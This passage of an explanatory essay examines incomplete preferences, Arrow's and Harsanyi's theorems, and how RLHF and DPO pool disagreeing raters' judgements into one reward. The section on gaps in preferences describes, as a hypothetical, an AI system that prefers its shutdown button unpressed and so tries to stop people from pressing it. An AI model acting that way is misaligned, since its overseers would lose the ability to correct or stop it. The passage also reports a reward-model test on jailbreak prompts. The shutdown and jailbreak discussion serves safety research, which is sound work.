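Allowing every swap would make David slightly worse off, so he wouldn't agree to it. But both gain from the third plan, which uses chance to keep the share of anchovy at 70% while replacing all the mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make a similar gain whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They conclude that agents will tend to fill such gaps in their preferences. They also list weaknesses in the argument. Its agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts,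 and the members might disagree about which offers to expect.

Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, and that an agent can give up the rule without filling the gaps in its preferences. He proposed replacing it with the *Caprice Rule*. The agent rejects a plan if another available plan scores at least as high by all its utility functions and higher by at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the remaining plans. An agent following this rule would never veto every swap, because the third plan scores higher than that by both functions.

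Wentworth objected that real agents don't know in advance what trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that agents can compare lotteries. Suppose the accountant in job A could become a musician, with a 10% chance of then moving on to A+ and a 90% chance of remaining a musician. Her expected scores from switching would be 9 for love and 1.1 for money. Keeping A is better if love has a weight of 0.4 (6 against 4.26), but the gamble is better if love has a weight of 0.6 (5.84 against 4). She therefore has no preference between them, so if she keeps A and misses the raise, she has not chosen a dominated strategy.

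### Does the agent end up with one objective anyway?

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proved more general results. He distinguishes agents whose preferences never force them into a sure loss from agents that never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when their preferences would permit it. To meet the stricter standard, his agents follow a rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each stage, the agent chooses from the plans that are acceptable at that point, excluding any that another of those plans previously dominated. Petersen shows that an agent that combines this rule with backward reasoning meets the stricter standard even when it is uncertain about the outcomes of its choices. Its preferences may have gaps and need not be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

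He also considers whether such an agent gradually comes to behave as though its preferences were complete. If it discovers that it has more choices to make among the same possible outcomes, its choices remain as arbitrary as before. If new outcomes appear, its earlier choices can rule out some later ones, but only to a limited extent. If the outcomes fall into separate classes, with each outcome comparable to all those in its own class and to no others, the agent always chooses arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

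Wentworth objected that, as he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that what matters is which plans were permissible at the outset. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk towards the hay, and an observer can then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that the mule preferred hay.

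The pizza example supports part of each view. If David's scores count double, mushroom gets 4 points and anchovy and pepperoni get 7 each. Someone maximising that total would always give up mushroom and wouldn't care how often anchovy became pepperoni, so they might choose the third plan. More generally, when an agent with a finite set of utility functions can randomise between its plans, every plan that is undominated by those functions maximises some weighted sum of them. An observer who sees the agent follow such a plan can therefore always describe it as maximising a single objective. But with equal weights, mushroom gets 3 points, anchovy 4 and pepperoni 5, and the best plan, also undominated, is to allow every swap. The observer has to infer the weights from the plan, so can't use them to explain why the agent chose that plan over the other.

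An agent that can have gaps in its preferences without being exploited may still have no reason to keep them. Thornley admits that it may be indifferent to filling them, since it would then behave in ways it already found acceptable. He calls this a serious limitation of his proposal to use gaps to make AI systems safe. The threat of exploitation doesn't force the agent to adopt a single objective, but anyone who wants it to remain without one may have to train it to keep its gaps.

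### When a goal can be a reward

Even complete preferences may not fit the kind of objective used in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an AI system to maximise its total reward over many steps. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

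In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney worked out when this is true. The goal has to satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, which concerns time. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses:

- one between "first step, then future F" and "future G";
- one between "first step, then future G" and "future F".

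Suppose that every school day is spent on either exam practice or music. Let the first step and F each be a day of practice, and let G be a day of music. A coin toss that gives either two days of practice or one day of music must then be exactly as good as one that gives either practice followed by music or a single day of practice. If a day of practice earns a reward of e and a day of music earns m, both coin tosses have an expected total reward of e + m/2.

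A teacher who thinks a mixed pair of days is worth more than the sum of its parts would prefer the second coin toss. Her preferences may satisfy all four of the original axioms, but no fixed reward for each kind of day can express them. An engineer could make the reward depend on the previous day too, in which case the system has to keep track of whatever history matters to her. (Bowling and his co-authors also allow rewards to count for less the later they come, at a rate that can vary from step to step.)

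### Gaps and strict priorities in AI safety

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI systems need preferences that are neither complete nor continuous. They study a game in which an AI system tries to help a person but has to learn what she wants from her choices. It can act, do nothing, or let her decide. They prove that if she is perfectly rational, the system always leaves her in control. If she makes mistakes, it leaves her in control only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

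Incomparable options make this harder. Developers often train chatbots by having people pick the better of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose between incomparable answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system that assumes complete preferences will treat this as irrational, so the guarantee for rational people no longer applies. They conclude that the system's model of the person's preferences must allow for gaps. A simpler first step might be to let people answer "neither". This argument is about gaps in the person's preferences, and it doesn't follow that the AI system needs gaps in its own.

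Thornley wants gaps in the AI system's own preferences. A system that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and one that prefers the button pressed will try to get them to press it. A system with no preference between the two might do neither. His disagreement with Wentworth therefore matters for shutting down AI systems, as well as for the pizza example.

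Benavoli and colleagues propose a different solution to the shutdown problem, giving obedience to shutdown instructions strict priority over every other task. The system compares two actions by how well they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break a tie. This violates continuity. A system that valued obeying at 1,000 points and finishing the task at 10 would accept up to a 1% risk of disobedience to finish, but a system with strict priority would accept none. Such preferences can be complete and transitive, yet no single real-valued expected-utility function can represent them. The drawback is that the system would abandon any task, however valuable, to reduce the risk of disobedience by one in a billion.

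Suppose the head teacher does satisfy every axiom. Different weights on her three values would still lead her to different states, as they did with the school's three groups, and each of the resulting objectives would be consistent. If she multiplied all her scores by −1, she would try to make exam results, breadth and stability as bad as possible. That objective would also be consistent, and no dealer could pump her for money, even though pursuing it would ruin the school.

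## Can different people's preferences be combined into one objective?

A head teacher torn between three values can decide alone how much of one to trade for another. When the three rows of the school table belong to three groups of people, the school needs a rule for combining their rankings into one. The obvious rule is to compare the states two at a time and rank higher whichever one the majority prefers.

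### Three improvements that lead back to the start

Suppose each group has one vote. Groups 1 and 2 vote to move from P to E, groups 2 and 3 vote to move from E to W, and groups 1 and 3 vote to move from W to P. A majority considers each move an improvement, but after all three the school is back where it began. Every group has voted according to its own preferences, winning two votes and losing one.

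The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Each group has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no objective can represent them. If reorganising the school costs money, governors who act on these preferences would keep paying for changes that lead back to where they started, as the stamp collector did.

The governors could avoid an endless cycle of votes by holding only two and dropping the loser of the first, but the result would then depend on which pair they voted on first. If they start with P against E and then put the winner against W, W wins. Starting with E against W leads to P, and starting with P against W leads to E. A chair who knows the groups' rankings can therefore get whichever state she likes by choosing the order.

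### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and others had studied particular voting rules, but the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that any reasonable rule should meet and asked which rules met them all. Such a rule takes everyone's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produces a ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form.

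- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody prefers X to Y, society ranks X above Y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preferences always become society's, whatever everybody else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of X and Y depends on how people rank X against Y, and not on how they rank either against anything else.

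If there are at least three options and a finite number of people (more than one), no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, which the school's cycle breaks. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this condition asks too much, because it expects groups to have a property that belongs to individuals. Arrow later defended the transitivity it requires because transitivity stops a group's choice from depending on the order in which options are compared. The chair of governors gets her power from that dependence.

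It doesn't help much to weaken the condition so that only society's strict preferences have to be transitive, and not its ties. Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, some set of people must then be able to impose whatever they all prefer, while any one of them can veto a preference that goes against her own. If all three groups have this power, society prefers one state to another only when nobody objects. This is the Pareto criterion again, except that P, E and W now count as tied.

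Anyone who wants a single objective has to keep social ordering, because without it there would be no ranking for the objective to represent. They have to relax one of the other conditions instead.

Unrestricted domain is a natural candidate, since many disagreements don't produce cycles. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people always gives a ranking if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes them less the further they are, on either side, from her favourite. With three options, this means that at least one must be nobody's last choice. The school example fails this condition because each state is some group's last choice. But suppose that, after some discussion, group 3 comes to prefer E to W. The states can then be placed in the order P, E, W, and E beats each of the others by two votes to one, even though the three groups still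 have different favourites. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern, though nothing guarantees that it will.

Other rules break independence. In a *Borda count* with three options, each group gives three points to its first choice, two to its second and one to its last. With the original rankings, every state gets six points. If group 3 moves E above W, then E gets seven points, P six and W five. E has overtaken P although no group has changed its mind about those two. The rule also rewards lying. If group 3 really does rank E second, it can turn E's victory into a three-way tie by pretending to rank it last. (When somebody raised this problem with Jean-Charles de Borda, he is supposed to have replied that his scheme was for honest people.)

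Independence is probably the easiest condition to give up. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required society's ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore not to depend on what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. It's not obvious why that information should be irrelevant. The reference-bundle measure of fair shares also violates independence, because it depends on which other bundles each person finds as good as her own.

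People could also grade the states instead of ranking them. If the numbers in the school table were grades, the median would be 7 for W, 6 for P and 5 for E, and ranking the states by median can't produce a cycle. But a 7 would have to mean the same to every group, and here it doesn't, because each group's scale runs from its own worst state to its own best. Similarly, Amartya Sen found that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid an impossibility like Arrow's unless those strengths are comparable between people.

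### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

The strongest argument for a single objective comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. His conditions apply to lotteries as well as to states. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them roughly as follows:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility.
- Society's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
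- If everybody finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y, so does society. If somebody also prefers X, society prefers X.

It follows that society's preferences maximise the expected value of

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ... + wₙuₙ,

where uᵢ is person i's utility and every weight wᵢ is positive.

To see why, we can describe each lottery by a list of the expected utilities it gives, one for each person. If two lotteries have the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Society's score for a lottery therefore depends only on its list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for the two. Society also maximises expected utility, so its score for the coin toss must be halfway between its scores for the two lotteries. A biased coin gives the corresponding weighted average in both cases. Only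 a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, perhaps with a constant added, behaves this way. The weights are positive because society prefers any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

Other rules can pick one option when everyone prefers another. Suppose two people can have utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), and a planner scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worse off. The outcomes score 0, 0 and 4. A coin toss between the first two has an expected score of 0, so she chooses (4, 4). But both people would prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5.

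Somebody who cares about equality might side with the planner, because after the toss one person has everything and the other nothing. Greaves notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject unanimity about gambles. Others doubt that society should satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Suppose a school has one scholarship and thinks it would be equally good to give it to either of two pupils. The independence axiom for lotteries then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to one of them. Peter Diamond objected to this sort of result in 1967, because the toss gives both pupils a fair chance.

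I find Diamond's objection hard to dismiss, but a planner can partly answer it by treating winning the scholarship in a fair draw as a different outcome from receiving it without one. She then has to decide how much a fair draw matters, and the pupils may disagree about that too.

Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with Arrow's. Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings of the options and must work for every combination of rankings they might have. Harsanyi's theorem uses preferences between lotteries, and *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 1991) classifies it as a single-profile result, meaning that it deals with one set of preferences at a time. If group 3 changed its tastes, the theorem would allow the school to use completely different weights. Mongin (1994) later proved an analogue for rules that must cover many possible sets of utilities.

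### The theorem leaves the weights open

As before, W scores highest for the school when the groups have equal weights (17 points, against 16 for P and 15 for E), but doubling group 1's weight puts E first and doubling group 3's puts P first.

Much smaller changes in the weights are enough to change the winner. Starting from equal weights, P overtakes W if group 1's weight rises by more than a sixth, and E overtakes P if that weight rises by more than a quarter. If group 3's weight rises by more than a third instead, P wins. Defending W by its total therefore requires knowing the groups' relative stakes quite precisely.

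All these objectives satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, so the groups could accept every step of his argument and still disagree about the school. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, agrees that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi thought he had justified ordinary utilitarianism, which counts everybody's welfare equally. One can always write the formula without weights, by doubling group 1's utilities instead of its weight, but the unit of each group's scale is arbitrary, so this only moves the choice of weights into the choice of units.

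Harsanyi had another argument that seems to support equal weights. He imagined an observer who has to choose between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the one she chooses. In the school example, she would have a one in three chance of belonging to each group. But before she can take an average, she has to decide whether being in group 1 at E is as good as being in group 3 at P, though both score 10. Two observers could answer differently without either making a mistake. Rawls used a similar thought experiment and concluded that people would choose by the position of the worst off rather than by the average.

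### Is the total a measure of welfare?

Sen raised a different objection, which applies even if everyone agrees on the weights. Group 2 scores E at 5 because it is indifferent between E and a coin toss between W and P. That might be because the group considers E halfway between P and W in welfare. But it might consider E only a quarter of the way from P to W, and accept E in place of the gamble because it dislikes risk. In that case, the score of 5 would combine the group's welfare with its attitude to risk.

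This affects what the sum means. Suppose everybody's scores are related to welfare in this way, with the first quarter of the welfare scale worth five points and the other three quarters worth five points in total. Adding up the scores then gives extra weight to gains by people who are low on the scale. Philosophers call this view *prioritarianism*, one of utilitarianism's main rivals. Sen accepted that Harsanyi's conditions imply a weighted sum of utilities, but denied that welfare has to be measured by those utilities.

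Harsanyi replied that society would choose by the same sum either way, so refusing to call its terms welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves admits that this misses Sen's point but argues that there may have been no definite point to grasp. Whether one cube is "twice as big" as another has no answer until we decide whether we mean the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that the meaning of "well-being" was similarly unsettled before economists worked out how to measure utility using gambles. If so, Harsanyi was free to settle it by adopting the gamble-based scale, provided he made clear that he was doing so.

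Other writers have looked for a more substantial answer. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add assumptions to Harsanyi's theorem to justify a utilitarian reading of its conclusion. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that an earlier reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored.

The dispute doesn't affect whether the school has a single objective, because the sum ranks the states the same way whatever its terms are called. It matters more to whether the school can justify that objective to the people affected. If the head teacher tells group 3 that W has the highest total welfare, and the scores partly reflect how much each group dislikes risk, group 3 can reasonably ask why attitudes to risk should affect the curriculum. Greaves may be right about what "well-being" means and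 still have no answer to group 3's question.

### Different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities. If they don't, a fixed weighted sum can leave everybody worse off by their own estimates. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

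They could tell the robot to split the cake, which gives each of them 20. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

Now suppose that the robot looks at the cake and maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights of r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it evenly scores 20. The robot therefore gives everything to Alice if r is above two thirds, gives everything to Bob if r is below one third, and splits the cake if r is in between. The colour can matter only if r is exactly one third or two thirds, when the robot could use it to break a tie, but even then one of the two would expect at most 20. So no fixed r lets both of them expect 27.

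The solution is to multiply each person's weight by the probability that she or he gave to what the robot has observed:

new weight of person i ∝ wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 90% and 10%. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob. If the cake is green, the weights become 10% and 90%. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto optimal plan has this form, for some starting weights. When people share the same beliefs, they assign the same probabilities and the weights never change, so Harsanyi's formula is a special case.

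The plan still maximises a single quantity, a weighted sum of what Alice expects by her beliefs and what Bob expects by his, with the weights fixed at the start. But this sum scores whole plans rather than ways of sharing a cake. An optimiser that only has fixed scores for the possible shares can't carry out the bet.

Critch (2017) explains why this could matter for AI in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which gives an earlier version of the result. Two countries might be deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If the terms of a shared system look worse to either of them than having its own, they may end up in an arms race, with less time to make their systems safe. Terms that allow for their different predictions could be more attractive to both. However, Critch and Russell acknowledge that the deal depends on the parties' willingness to uphold it once the evidence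 shows who has won. Bob, for example, may be less willing to honour the bet once he sees that the cake is red.

It is also doubtful that the robot should respect this kind of unanimity. If the probability of a red cake is p, the bet gives Alice an expected utility of 30p and Bob 30(1 − p), for a total of 30. An even split gives them 20 each. No value of p makes the bet better than the split for both of them, so they agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake's colour. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say about their own tastes but not about facts, which would allow a planner to refuse the bet. Pitis (2023) makes a related criticism of a later version of the result, by Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. If the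 system knows more than the people it serves, the outcome can be bad for them as a group, so it would be better to bring their beliefs together first.

That seems right where the system has good evidence it can share. It helps less when people have seen the same evidence and still disagree, the case Critch and Russell assume. But even then, the shifting weights can be hard to justify. If group 2 turned out to be wrong about how exam teaching affects university admissions, its preferences would count for less from then on, although its children would have as much at stake as before.

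### Different degrees of patience

Pitis shows that weights also have to shift when people discount the future at different rates. A *discount factor* of 0.9 means that a reward loses 10% of its value with each period of delay. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play in every period. Work earns a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and play earns 0.5 with a factor of 0.5. The two aims could also belong to two people. If the aims have equal weights, the possible plans have these values.

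| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Seen from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But if the weights are equal again tomorrow, play is back to 0.5 and work to 0.3, so the agent puts off work for another day. It does the same every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table, even though each choice is the best one by the objective it uses that day.

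To avoid this, the agent has to be *dynamically consistent*, meaning that its preferences today about what to do tomorrow match those it will have tomorrow. Pitis assumes the expected-utility axioms and requires society to be indifferent whenever everybody is, then proves that no rule with fixed weights can guarantee dynamic consistency if the discount factors may differ. The solution is to multiply each aim's weight by its own discount factor after every period. With equal weights at the start, this gives the following shares.

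| Periods passed | Weight of work (factor 0.9) | Weight of play (factor 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

After three periods, for example, the weights are in the ratio 0.9³ to 0.5³, or 0.729 to 0.125. An agent that uses these weights plays once and then works, as it planned.

So a single objective is still possible, but it can't give a fixed score to working or playing, because the score depends on how much time has passed. An engineer can track the current weights by adding one number per aim to the description of the state. This is a small technical change, but it means people have to agree on how the weights will change as well as on what they are now.

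It also gives the people who make the agreement a lot of power over those who come later. Suppose group 1's children are about to leave the school, so its discount factor is 0.5 a year. Group 3 expects to send children there for decades and has a factor of 0.9. If the two groups start with equal weights, group 1 has 15% of their combined weight three years later. The original parents may not mind, since they cared little about what happened after their children left. But by then group 1 consists of new parents, who care about the present as much as the old ones did and never agreed to the arrangement.

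Pitis recognises this problem and suggests letting the weights drift back towards people's current preferences. In another version of the example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play. If it stuck to the original plan, it would play once and then work forever. If current preferences instead make up 5% of the weights at each update, it plays once, works for 23 periods and then plays in every tenth period. By the standards of the first period, this plan is worth 3.163 instead of 3.200, so the first decision-maker loses very little. Somebody still has to choose the percentage, and at the school, group 1 would want a higher one than group 3.

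## What do AI systems learn from the pooled judgements of people who disagree?

A company that trains a chatbot also has to combine many people's preferences, but it seldom chooses how much weight to give each person's. It pays people to compare answers, pools the results and fits one scoring function to all of them. This procedure settles disagreements by a definite rule, even if nobody at the company has thought about what the rule is.

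### From comparisons to a score

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard method, raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a number. The *Bradley–Terry model* links the numbers to the choices:

probability that a rater picks a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r(a) is the reward for answer a. Equal rewards predict a coin toss, a gap of 1 predicts that a wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Training adjusts the rewards until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

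*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the answer the rater chose and lowers that of the other. It uses the same formula, but the reward now measures how much more likely the chatbot is to give an answer than the original model was. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that both methods often assume all raters have the same preferences.

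The assumption enters because r depends only on the answer, not on the rater. Suppose 70% of the recorded choices favour a over b. Every rater might slightly prefer a and pick it seven times in ten, or 70% of raters might always pick a while the other 30% always pick b. The fitted gap in r is 0.85 in both cases. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), fitting the model this way implicitly treats people's differing feedback as noisy estimates of one true preference. That is reasonable if the raters are all trying to spot the same arithmetic mistake, but much less so if they disagree about religion.

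### A vote count inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following. They proved that when raters differ, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, meaning by how often each answer beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and rewards that can take any value.

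At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, even if the predictions for particular pairs are wrong. An answer can have more predicted wins than another only if its reward is higher, so the rewards follow the order of total wins.

Suppose we fit a reward model to the school groups' choices between P, E and W, counting one win each time a group ranks one state above another. The three states tie, as they did in the earlier Borda count, so they all get the same reward. The model then predicts that either state in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, so its predictions don't show the majority cycle.

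Now add a copy of E with an uglier uniform, which every group ranks just below E.

| State | Wins among three | Wins among four | Fitted reward among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (more exam teaching) | 3 | 6 | 0.53 |
| W (wider curriculum) | 3 | 5 | 0.17 |
| P (present school) | 3 | 4 | −0.17 |
| Copy of E | – | 3 | −0.53 |

E now comes first, even though no group has changed its mind about P, E or W. The model predicts that E would win 59% of comparisons with W, although only one group in three prefers E to W. Arrow's independence condition was meant to rule out this kind of influence. Changing how often each pair comes up can have a similar effect. If the groups compare only the original three states, but each pair that includes E comes up twice as often as the pair P and W, then W comes first. The people who choose the comparisons therefore influence the objective.

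Borda count also ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and the company asks whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the students come from richer families and would rather read something else, the grant information loses most of its comparisons, even if the other 20% can't afford college without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons like these, however many there are.

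Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing standards on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and another on both together. The combined model's training data did not include which standard the raters had used. They then gave the models a safe and a harmful answer to each of several *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

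| Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model traded helpfulness against harm at a rate nobody had chosen. For the last row, Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score with a range, which tends to be wide where raters seem to have used different standards, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. Without that cautious rule, the same model did worse than the ordinary one, scoring the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time. The improvement therefore came from deciding to treat disputed answers as bad ones. That makes sense for instructions on building a weapon, but it could make the Pell Grant problem worse, since students disagree about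 the value of that information too. The experiment measured only the scores, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put limits on how badly pooled training can serve its users. A chatbot's policy is its set of probabilities for giving each possible answer. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of the ratio

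average utility of the best policy / average utility of the policy that the method produces.

A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had. The definition assumes that utilities are comparable between people, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so it starts from something like Harsanyi's sum with equal weights.

Each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model, picking a over b with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(a) − u(b))), where u is her own utility. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, although a higher value makes choices less random. At β = 5, a user who values a at 1 and b at 0 picks a 99% of the time, while a user who values them only 0.1 apart picks the one she values more 62% of the time. How often users make mistakes therefore gives some information about how strongly they feel.

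However, comparisons don't give enough weight to strong preferences. Suppose that β = 5 and that 20% of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. On average, a is worth 0.20 and each of the others 0.08. But a strong preference can't raise the chance of picking a above 100%, so a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. If each user makes just one comparison, the data contain almost no evidence that a has a higher average value.

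Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to show that, with one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

They prove that the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | 1.08 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
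| Upper limit for RLHF without the penalty | 1.17 | 6.42 | 25.00 |

RLHF's actual worst case lies somewhere between the two rows. For large β, it is at least about twice the lowest possible figure.

The results are worse when the chatbot has to stay close to the original model, as it does in practice. RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit. DPO does equally badly because it is equivalent to RLHF in this setting.

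The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. Take β = 5 again, and suppose that 3% of users value b at 1 and the other two at 0, while 97% value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. If 99% of the answers drawn for comparison are c, then a and b are hardly ever compared with each other. Against c, b wins 3.6% of the time and a wins 3.2%, so b gets the higher reward. Suppose also that the original chatbot almost never says c, and that the penalty keeps c rare. Training then selects b over a, although b has an average utility of 0.03 and a has 0.19.

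*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this problem because it doesn't fit rewards. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. For the school, that means choosing P, E and W with equal probability. Adding the copy of E doesn't change these probabilities, since E beats the copy and does as well as the copy against everything else. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the limit on moving away from the original model.

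But its guarantee concerns the average user. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not extend to subgroups, so a minority could still do very badly. A lottery also suits a chatbot, which answers the same question many times, better than it suits a school, which can adopt only one curriculum. Distortion measures the loss in the worst possible population, so these results don't show how much real users lose.

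### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that each answer's reward can be set separately. In practice, a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it relies on features they share with rated ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple version in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad class of similar methods can then rank answer a above answer b even if every rater prefers b. This violates the Pareto condition, which Borda count satisfies when rewards can be set separately. The fitted rewards can also contradict the majority on some pair of answers even when other weights would match the majority on every pair.

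A small example based on theirs shows how this happens. Suppose answers differ in length and warmth. For 60% of raters, an answer's score is its length plus its warmth. For the other 40%, it is half the warmth minus the length. All the raters like warmth, but they disagree about length.

| Answer | Length | Warmth | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
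| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.54 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| e (new) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.65 | 0.24 |

Raters compare only a, b and c. The 60% rank them in that order and the 40% in the reverse order, so a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each by 60% to 40%. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires a weight of 0.27 on length and zero on warmth. The model then scores d above e, although every rater prefers e.

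More comparisons would help here, but they don't always help. Ge and colleagues show that the failure can persist even when raters have compared the two answers directly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), their construction relies on two almost identical answers, so ranking them correctly barely improves the fit. Ge and colleagues also design a different rule that respects both unanimity and consistent majorities. It is unclear how often the problem arises in practice, because a large neural network learns its own features and has much more freedom than two fixed weights.

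### How often do raters disagree?

Measured disagreement varies a lot between datasets. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, analysed MultiPref, in which two paid crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. By contrast, *TaP* (2025) reports almost 80% agreement among its raters, who could answer A, B or tie.

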